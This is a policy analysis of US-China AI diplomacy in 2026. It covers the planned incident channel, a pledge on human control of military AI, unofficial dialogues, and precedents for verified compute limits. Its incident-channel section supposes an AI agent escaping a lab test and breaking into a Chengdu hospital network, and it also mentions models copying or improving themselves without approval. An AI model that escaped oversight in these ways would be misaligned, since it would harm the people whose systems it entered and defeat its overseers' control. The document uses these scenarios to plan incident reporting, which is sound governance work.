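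China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside the trade talks.

The officials in Geneva had little to offer each other because the Americans had ruled out any discussion of chips. The new negotiators, Bessent and He, also handle tariffs and farm purchases, so they could in principle exchange a concession on AI for one on something else. A compute-sharing agreement would probably need exchanges of that kind. But a quarrel over trade could now stop the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

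The two presidents met in Washington later that week. China's Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes that text and describes the White House's version as similar, except that it uses the term "super intelligence" throughout instead of "AI" and says the leaders had agreed to do so. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House named the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

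The disagreement over wording is small, but it illustrates a larger weakness. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had decided, so if they later disagree about what counts as an incident, they will have no signed text to settle the matter.

The two countries left the details of their new AI dialogue for later. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. A person involved on the Chinese side said there were few details because time had been very short in September, and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems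 in November.

### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue, which he described as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warns against illusions about how far the two countries differ. In the speech, he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, which would be level 3. This was an expectation rather than an agreement, and Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails.

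Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he called for better coordination against its security risks and said that it must always remain under human control. Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for cooperation. The account doesn't mention the incident channel, model testing or a date for the next round of talks.

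The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries shared a rule that a human must be involved in any major military operation. If both governments mean it, this commitment is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the broader rule appears in no written statement from the talks.

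The rule's meaning is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve an operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Under the first reading, an officer could authorise a week of attacks in advance and let an AI system choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor the rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports clear limits but told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war. Without them, officials will find it hard to say which decisions the rule should cover.

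BigGo Finance's report of "minimum guardrails" from the same meeting warrants similar caution, because the phrase doesn't appear in the Chinese account and Bessent didn't use it when he listed the results. The phrase may loosely describe the understanding about human control. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his speech at the summit, though he also said that people had to watch the technology and be careful with it.

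The promised round of the dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that the round would be on the 27th, apparently of November, and that the two teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. Gilad Abiri's 24 November commentary on the Chinese business site 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), also treated the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place, and no result is known. The dialogue therefore can't yet be counted as having reached level 3, though a missed date would not prove that the talks had failed, since the Geneva meeting took six months to arrange.

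Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They would have to deal with tariffs and the trade truce, both of which had deadlines, so they would again have less time for AI.

### How the incident channel might work

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and got into a hospital's network in Chengdu, for example, the company would have to notice and tell the US government before Washington could warn Beijing.

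Existing incident-reporting rules are not designed for warning another country. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is far too slow for an international warning, and the report goes to the state rather than the federal government. China's cybersecurity rules set a one-hour limit for serious incidents that affect critical infrastructure, but they apply to computer networks in general, and a developer might not consider a strange result in its own laboratory a network incident.

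Once officials know about the escape, they have to decide whether to call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, Triolo's trigger would require a call as soon as the agent got in, while Chan's would let the Americans wait to see whether the hospital stopped working.

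A low threshold would mean more calls about minor events, and companies would dislike having their failures reported to China. However, the staff on each side would get to know each other and learn how the other side investigates. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years and then be needed for the first time during a crisis. The low threshold seems better, at least for a trial period, provided the first reports can be short.

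The call would be difficult to make. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would have strong reason to report an accident and would be unlikely to announce an attack, but the two could look the same from inside the hospital's network. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, asks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. His article appears in The Straits Times' preview of the talks.

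Saying "this was an accident" would not be enough, since an attacker would say the same. The Americans could offer the agent's logs, which record what it did and perhaps the reasoning it wrote out. The Chinese could use those logs to find the agent and shut it out, but they could also learn what an unreleased American model can do and how its developer tests it. Triolo says the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance on a minimum report, such as the systems affected, the time the agent entered and the steps needed to block it, and leave out how the developer trained the model.

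Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff answer the line, either in the countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Sisson adds that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Engineers can tell whether an intrusion looks like a known fault, but they can't promise that the United States isn't attacking China. A president can make that promise, but would be slow to reach outside working hours and might not understand the logs. The channel therefore probably needs both, with a rule about when the engineers must alert the leaders. The two governments have published no such rule and have not said who would staff the line.

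Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out the most detailed Chinese agenda in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It recommends that the two countries first agree on how to grade risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a party that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would go beyond a hotline, which lets each side decide when to call. A reporting duty with such consequences would be the first AI commitment between the two countries that either could accuse the other of breaking.

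The same commentary argues that without reports there will be no record of cases to show how the risks develop. This could matter for compute because, in the worked example, a government's willingness to accept limits depended on how likely it thought a catastrophe was. Each government now gets most of its evidence about the other country's accidents from the press or its own spies. A shared record of incidents might bring their estimates closer together, whether by raising or lowering them, before either country had suffered a disaster of its own.

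Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks cooperation may move slowly at the federal level and that California could try out a framework first. A state framework could work for domestic reporting, since many leading American developers are based in California. It would not solve the problem in Chengdu, where China would want an assurance from the federal government.

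### What unofficial dialogues contributed

Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, began earlier than the official ones and covered more topics. In them, scholars and retired officials discuss what their governments can't or won't discuss yet. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two of its leading figures, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen, wrote in 2020 about putting some targets off limits to weapons that use AI.

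The group also worked on a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, which deals with the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda. If one side uses "loss of control" to mean that a model has copied itself to an outside server, and the other uses it to mean that a model has given a politically unacceptable answer, they will disagree about which incidents to report. It is much safer for scholars to discover this difference in a seminar than for officials to discover it during a cyberattack.

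Scientists have come closer than either government to addressing compute. Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement of red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. They said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also called on governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

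Each country would register its own large training runs. This would not limit them, but a government has to know about large runs to enforce a ceiling, so a register would be a useful start on level 4. The prohibition on unapproved self-improvement resembles Plan A's central rule. The signatories gave nothing up by endorsing these measures, and the professors among them didn't have to explain the register's contents to Nvidia's shareholders or the Chinese security services.

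The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, months before the US and Chinese governments met there.

The influence of the unofficial dialogues on the official talks is hard to establish. Presidents rarely credit such meetings, and participants have an interest in believing that their work mattered. Still, the subjects overlap, and people like Fu Ying can talk to both scholars and officials. The dialogues seem to have given the governments a vocabulary and some tested ideas, but could not give them a reason to accept limits. The dialogues continued throughout 2025 while the official talks lapsed.

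### Whether the talks could lead to compute limits

No official text from these talks is known to mention a limit on compute. The statements and summaries cover risks, human control and incidents, but not ceilings on chips or training runs, or inspection of data centres. Chips have come up mostly in Chinese complaints about American restrictions. China protested in Geneva in 2024, and its foreign and commerce ministries objected again in November 2026 to the new rule on rented chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, who says the United States must take concrete steps to undo the damage. According to Reuters, Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and he also defended the new chip restrictions.

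Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He reasons that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This fits the bargaining problem described earlier, in which two sides see little need to compromise because both expect to do well. McGuire still thinks dialogue can help each government understand the risks, according to VOA, so he is not arguing against levels 1 and 2.

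Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks, but that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A government that feels secure has little to lose by talking. But in the worked example, the same confidence raised the level of danger at which the United States would accept a cap on its compute. So the conditions that made the September agreement possible may also make level 4 harder to reach.

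Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, favours shared terms for AI risks but no sharing of core technology. His position would support an incident channel and perhaps an exchange of tests, but it would rule out the part of Plan A in which companies publish their algorithms. Some limits on compute could still be compatible with it, since inspectors can count chips without learning how a model works. A Chinese negotiator who took Liu's position might therefore find a plain quota easier to accept than the full plan, even though the latter offers China more.

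Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment suggest that the two countries do safety work in parallel, each testing its own models for the same dangers and comparing results where possible. This suits governments that don't trust each other, because neither has to wait for the other or show it the models. It could also produce tools that later negotiators would need, such as a common test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Abiri's commentary on Caixin (财新网) proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Even if both imposed the same duties, each would still regulate only its own companies. The weakness of parallel work is that a country's models can pass every agreed test while it goes on building data centres as fast as it likes.

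The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States talk to China but sign nothing, which is close to what both governments have done so far. This approach avoids the risk that Washington keeps a promise and Beijing doesn't. It may be good enough for warnings about incidents, since each side benefits from a warning whether or not a treaty requires it. It would be much riskier for a cap on compute. A company that cancels a data centre because its foreign rivals have promised to cancel theirs loses years if they break that promise, and its government would want a written agreement, inspectors and a penalty for violations before asking it to cancel.

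Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could lay the groundwork for later ones. They may be right that small steps build trust, but the talks have moved slowly compared with the technology. The two governments took 28 months after the Geneva meeting to agree in principle on an incident channel. If AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate, another 28 months from September 2026 would end in January 2029, just after the time when Plan A's supporters most want limits in place.

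## What the two governments have agreed on other issues

The United States and China have sometimes agreed on other matters much faster than they agreed on AI incidents. In October 2025 they paused a trade war three weeks after China announced sweeping controls on minerals that American factories need. But in their quickest agreements, they either restored something they already had or promised restraint that neither side would verify. Verified limits on compute would require new equipment and inspectors.

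The table lists twelve episodes since 1979. In three of them, a shock produced no new agreement.

| Episode | What came before | Time taken | Legal force and checks | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science agreement, 1979 | Diplomatic relations began | Four weeks after relations began | Signed agreement; joint projects | Renewed repeatedly |
| Military maritime agreement, 1998 | Taiwan Strait crisis, 1995–96 | 22 months after the crisis | Signed agreement to hold talks; no limits to check | Talks continued, with interruptions |
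| Aircraft collision, 2001 | The collision was the shock | 11 days to free the crew | No new agreement | Military contacts shrank, then recovered from 2002 |
| Climate announcement, 2014 | No acute crisis | About nine months | Political commitment; each counts its own emissions | US left the Paris Agreement twice |
| Pledge on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Intrusions, criminal charges, threat of sanctions | Under four weeks after reports of planned sanctions | Political commitment; no inspections | Fewer detected intrusions, then US claims of a breach in 2018 |
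| Nuclear-security centre, 2016 | No acute crisis | Five years from signing to opening | Signed agreement; joint work on site | Opened in Beijing |
| COVID-19, 2020 | The pandemic was the shock | None reached | No new agreement | Each blamed the other |
| Audit inspections, 2022 | US law threatened to expel Chinese companies from stock exchanges | 20 months after the law | Signed agreement; US inspectors read the files | Full access that year |
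| Balloon, 2023 | The balloon was the shock | None reached | No new agreement | China refused a call |
| Military talks restored, 2023 | China had cut them off | 15 months after the cut-off | Political commitment; no limits to check | Senior officers spoke within five weeks |
| Science agreement renewed, 2024 | Old agreement was expiring | 16 months | Signed agreement; joint projects | Narrower, and excludes AI |
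| Trade truce, 2025 | Tariffs and mineral controls | Three weeks after China's October controls | Political commitment; trade figures | Extended to January 2027 amid complaints |

### Military contacts

In 1995 and early 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The crisis ended without fighting. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*. It provides for an annual meeting, normally lasting two or three days, where officers can discuss topics such as how ships should communicate when they meet. Neither side has to limit, announce or show anything. The details of the talks stay confidential, and either side can end the agreement with three months' notice.

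The crisis gave both militaries a reason to talk, but the two presidents settled on the agreement a year and a half later, at a calm summit in October 1997. Improved relations may have contributed to the agreement as much as the crisis did.

The 1998 agreement did little to help when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans landed their damaged aircraft on Hainan without permission. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the US government wrote that it was very sorry for the death and the landing. Because the agreement set no rules for pilots and did not require either side to answer an urgent call, diplomats had to work out the release themselves.

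The Pentagon then reviewed its contacts with the Chinese military and cautiously resumed them, with senior defence talks restarting in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The maritime talks also continued. The US Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) describes a meeting in Shanghai a year after the collision, which was only the third annual meeting although the agreement was four years old. U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) reports another round in Hawaii more than a decade later.

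Each government has also cut off military contact in protest. The United States did so after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015) recounts. China cancelled the maritime talks and two other military channels in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. China refused, and later said that the shooting had not created the proper atmosphere for a call. This is a bad precedent for the AI incident channel, since an AI accident that looked like an attack would raise tensions far more than the balloon did.

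Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks in November 2023. The balloon incident had shown the danger of suspending them, but it also delayed their return because the secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing over it. The talks resumed only after months of ministerial visits and China's removal of a defence minister who was under American sanctions. Once the presidents had agreed, senior officers could speak within weeks because the channels already existed. In September 2026 Xi was again asking for regular military dialogue and better ways to prevent crises, according to The Straits Times' *5 takeaways from Trump’s summit with Xi in Washington*.

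### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

The cyber pledge is the closest precedent for restraint in a digital activity that a government can hide. In 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of having stolen companies' secrets for years. American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In April 2015 Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions over malicious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. Two months later the American government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken the records of millions of employees.

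At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. On 16 September Obama said publicly that he was prepared to act (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, 2015). The presidents announced the pledge on 25 September. Xi faced an embarrassing visit rather than a grave threat, so this was more a case of deliberate pressure with a deadline than a crisis.

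The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a pledge on commercial hacking (item 48). The two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold a high-level dialogue twice a year and set up a hotline, but the agreement did not provide for inspections.

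The pledge did not cover spying for national security, so the theft of the personnel records probably would not have broken it. Rollins and colleagues point out that China appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. This was a real concession, but it made compliance depend on the hackers' purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. For example, hackers later collected files on navigation software from an American company, and those files could have interested either a manufacturer or an air force.

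The best figures on compliance come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 262 intrusions by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, the monthly count in the study fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. The count had already fallen by over 40% by July 2015, two months before the pledge, and it fell by more than 85% over the next ten months.

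It is hard to credit the signing itself, because the steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement, NDTV reported. FireEye suggests that somebody may have held the hackers back to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. Xi was also bringing military hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for their own ends, which might have reduced the theft anyway. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, gave more credit to American pressure, telling Fortune (2016) that public exposure, the criminal charges and the threat of sanctions had all contributed. Some former officials and security experts quoted by MIT Technology Review doubt that commercial theft was ever a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi gave up little by signing.

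Detected intrusions could also have fallen because hackers hid them better. FireEye sees some regions and customers better than others, and an article for the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing intended only to stop getting caught. Even after the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. The groups also entered four firms in the semiconductor business, though FireEye saw no data leave them.

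For more than two years, there was little proof that China had broken the pledge. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of blatant breaches and noted that the pledge's ambiguities made other breaches hard to prove. That July, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said most people thought the pledge was holding. Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, reports his view and a warning that the growing trade war could destroy the pledge.

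By November, Attorney General Jeff Sessions was saying that China had not kept its commitment. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency agreed but told reporters that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post. Joyce was accusing China of a breach, so his concession is good evidence that the pledge, or the pressure behind it, had some effect.

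The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) argues that theft was rising again. It cites two security companies, FireEye, which reported that dormant hacking groups had become active again, and CrowdStrike, which saw Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume. But the office was defending tariffs on China, and some of its evidence predates Xi's pledge and so doesn't bear on it. For example, it describes charges against Chinese intelligence officers over a hacking campaign against aerospace and technology companies that prosecutors dated from 2010 to May 2015.

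The pledge probably helped keep commercial theft down for two or three years. The twice-yearly dialogue that accompanied it met three times under Obama. The Trump administration replaced it with a forum that met in 2017 and then lapsed.

A limit on compute would be harder to check from outside than a limit on hacking. A company whose designs are stolen can call in investigators, who may publish what they find. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, sees such private intelligence as a way to make cyber agreements workable. A secret training run would have no victim to start an inquiry. China also lost little by stopping its hacking, since it could resume at any time, whereas a company that stopped building data centres would take years to recover the lost time.

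### The trade truce of 2025

The trade truce is the closest to MACD, because it rests on each side's power to damage the other's industry. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. China also began to control exports of seven rare earth metals. Some rare earths are used in the strong magnets in motors and missiles. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Within weeks of the new controls, Ford had to close a Chicago car plant because it lacked magnets.

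In May the two governments agreed to suspend most of the new tariffs for 90 days, then spent the summer accusing each other of breaking the deal. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies on its blacklist. China replied on 9 October with much broader controls on mineral exports, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff from 1 November. He and Xi reached an agreement in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. This agreement fits the definition of a deal forced by a crisis better than any other in the table, because both leaders expected serious damage within weeks.

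Both governments kept most of their trade restrictions on each other. China postponed its October controls on rare earths but kept those from April in place, as Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported. Trump halved a tariff he had linked to fentanyl, from 20% to 10%, but the total tariff on Chinese goods was still 47%, according to Shorouk News.

China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, so the two governments had already linked trade in minerals to trade in compute. Gallium is used in semiconductors, and China produces 99% of the raw metal. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says China's export controls helped make Washington back down.

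China's compliance has been uneven. In September 2026 Bessent said China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans but lagging on other farm goods. It had pledged to buy at least $17 billion of these other goods a year, and it bought $3.9 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026). At an even pace it would have bought about $9.9 billion in that time, although it made the pledge only in May. American officials said rare-earth deliveries were also falling short. A former official told The National that some people in Washington believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered".

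China objected to American sanctions on two Chinese companies over Cuban oil shipping, and its commerce ministry said the November rule on rented chips violated what the two presidents had agreed.

Neither side has ended the truce over these complaints, but it remains temporary. In September they extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. Washington had first considered three to six months and Beijing wanted longer, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026). On 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium ban until 27 January. The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

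The two countries reached a deal quickly and had kept it in place for 13 months because each could harm the other. Neither needed inspectors, because manufacturers notice when their magnets don't arrive and customs figures show how many soybeans China has bought. The truce also only required exporters to resume trade that had flowed a few months earlier. Under Plan A, the two countries would have to spend years building the means to harm each other.

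A government can also withhold minerals gradually, for example by delaying a few licences and granting them the following week, which makes the threat believable and tempting to use. China has used its control of minerals to push back against tariffs, chip restrictions and a blacklist. Kokotajlo wants to prevent this kind of routine bargaining over compute by making the compute switch ruinous for whoever uses it. The trade record suggests he is right to expect that governments would be tempted to bargain this way.

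Both governments are trying to end the dependence on each other that keeps the truce in place. Trump has made deals for rare earths with Australia and several Asian countries, though Semafor reports that these supplies will take years to arrive. China is building its own chips. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, thinks Beijing can accept a short truce because the Americans will have to come back and ask for magnets. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that China has only suspended the restrictions aimed at the United States and has kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to the American military.

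These dependencies grew out of decades of ordinary trade. MACD would require both governments to create a new one deliberately and preserve it for ten years. Nothing in the trade war suggests that either government wants to become more vulnerable for the sake of stability.

### COVID-19

The pandemic was a far larger shock than any of these disputes, and it threatened both countries at once. The two governments also had earlier work and promises to build on. Both had helped fight Ebola in West Africa in 2014, and the White House thanked China in its *FACT SHEET* (2014) for contributions of about $130 million. In the 2015 outcome list, the two governments promised closer cooperation on public health and full implementation of the international rules on reporting outbreaks.

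None of this produced an agreement in 2020. The United States offered in early January to send disease experts, but China let American specialists in only as members of a World Health Organization mission in February. The two governments soon blamed each other for the outbreak, and in July each closed one of the other's consulates. When another international team visited Wuhan in 2021 and asked for raw patient data on early cases, Chinese officials gave it summaries instead.

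The United States and China cooperated against Ebola, which broke out in other countries, so neither government had reason to blame the other. COVID-19 began in China, and an honest inquiry might have embarrassed the Chinese government. An AI disaster would probably also begin in one country, at a laboratory the other could identify. Both governments could then consider the risk greater, but the country at fault could be less willing to open its records.

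### Agreements without an acute crisis

The two governments have also signed agreements when nothing was forcing them to. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the science agreement in January 1979, 30 days after the countries opened diplomatic relations. It let their scientists work together on subjects from physics to farming, and successive governments renewed it for over four decades.

Renewing the agreement again took 16 months, from August 2023, when it was due to expire, to December 2024. The negotiators extended the old text twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse before they finished. The new agreement covers only basic research. Washington agreed to keep cooperating on science only after critical and emerging technologies, including AI, were excluded.

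Climate talks went faster. American and Chinese officials negotiated privately for about nine months before Obama and Xi announced their targets in November 2014. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Each country chose its own target and would count its own emissions. Their national measurement institutes later agreed to cooperate on the science of measuring greenhouse gases (item 37 in the 2015 outcome list).

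Obama and Xi's 2014 climate announcement helped bring about the Paris Agreement a year later, but it couldn't bind Obama's successor. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in his first term and again in his second, and the country missed its 2025 emissions target. A later president could abandon a voluntary ceiling on compute in the same way.

Cooperation on nuclear security was slower and more practical. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material. That work stopped after a congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a training centre in Beijing for people who protect nuclear material, and it opened in 2016. They also converted a small Chinese research reactor so that it no longer ran on highly enriched uranium, which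 can be used in a bomb.

Both governments wanted to keep such material away from terrorists, and neither had to reduce its own arsenal. Level 3 cooperation on AI would have a similar appeal, since the two could compare ways to stop criminals from misusing a model. But American fear of Chinese spying ended the laboratory exchange in 1999, even though the exchange was useful and technically sound, and the same could happen to cooperation on AI.

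### What each has let the other inspect

Both countries admit international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites. They inspect each other less often, and mostly for trade. American officials check Chinese drug factories, and Chinese officials audit American slaughterhouses that want to sell meat to China. American customs officers have worked in Chinese ports and asked Chinese officials to scan suspicious containers bound for the United States. In 2015 the two governments agreed to expand that programme.

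Two other cases come closer to what level 4 would require. Since 2004 an understanding between the commerce ministries has allowed American officials to visit Chinese companies and check how they use sensitive American goods. China often delayed these visits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would restrict exports to companies it could not check within a fixed period. By December it had completed enough visits to take about 25 Chinese companies off a warning list.

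The dispute over audits lasted much longer. Companies that sell shares in the United States must let an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect their auditors. China refused to allow full inspections for more than a decade, partly because it said the audit files might contain state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would expel Chinese companies from American exchanges after three years without inspections. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they read complete audit files and questioned the auditors. In December 2022 the regulator announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

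Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China thus admitted the inspectors after some of its most sensitive companies had arranged to leave. Under a compute agreement, it might similarly open commercial data centres to inspection but exclude military ones.

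In both cases, China let Americans look inside Chinese companies because the United States had set a date by which those companies would otherwise lose something valuable. This supports the idea of supplying chips in batches to sites that admit inspectors, though less strongly now that Beijing is turning American chips away. Neither case shows how Washington would respond to the same pressure. No known bilateral agreement has put Chinese inspectors inside an American facility as sensitive as a leading AI company's data centre.

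Twelve episodes are too few to calculate the odds of an agreement, and they are not a random sample. Most are famous because the two sides signed something or a crisis made the news. Proposals that officials quietly dropped are missing. The episodes also affect one another, since the balloon incident came during a break in military talks and the chip controls helped cause the fight over minerals. China also has far more economic power to bring to a negotiation than it did in 1998.

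None of the twelve agreements set a verified limit on either country's military or technological strength. The two governments have seldom tried to negotiate such a limit, so its absence doesn't necessarily mean they would refuse one.

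## Arms control agreements reached after a crisis and without one

The United States and the Soviet Union set verified limits on their most powerful weapons, though they trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now. Two of their early nuclear agreements came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and are the main reason people expect a crisis to bring arms control. The treaties that limited missiles came later, in calmer years and after long negotiations.

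### How a crisis could produce an agreement

A crisis raises leaders' estimates of the danger, which in the worked example was enough to turn a refusal into an acceptance. It also frees up their time, because they set other business aside, and gives them political cover, because a senator who would normally attack a concession may hesitate a month after a near disaster. Leaders in a hurry can't design much themselves, so they tend to adopt an existing plan.

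The political scientist John Kingdon described this process in 1984, in a book on American policymaking. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his model as three "streams" that flow through politics independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they must address, often after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, usually for years and without a deadline. The politics stream consists of elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when somebody can join the three streams, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting. A crisis acts mainly on the problem stream. If the specialists have no proposal ready, the window may close before they write one.

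The AI Futures Project published Plan A so that a plan would be ready when a crisis came. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. But Kingdon was writing about policy windows in one government, and a treaty needs a window in two governments at once.

*Ripeness* (Zartman, 2000) argues that two parties to a conflict start to negotiate seriously only when both believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that is painful to both and that neither can win by escalating. Each must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it. They then take up proposals that have usually been "in the air for a long time". After South African and Cuban forces fought each other to a draw in southern Angola in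 1987 and 1988, an American mediator obtained a settlement he had sought for years.

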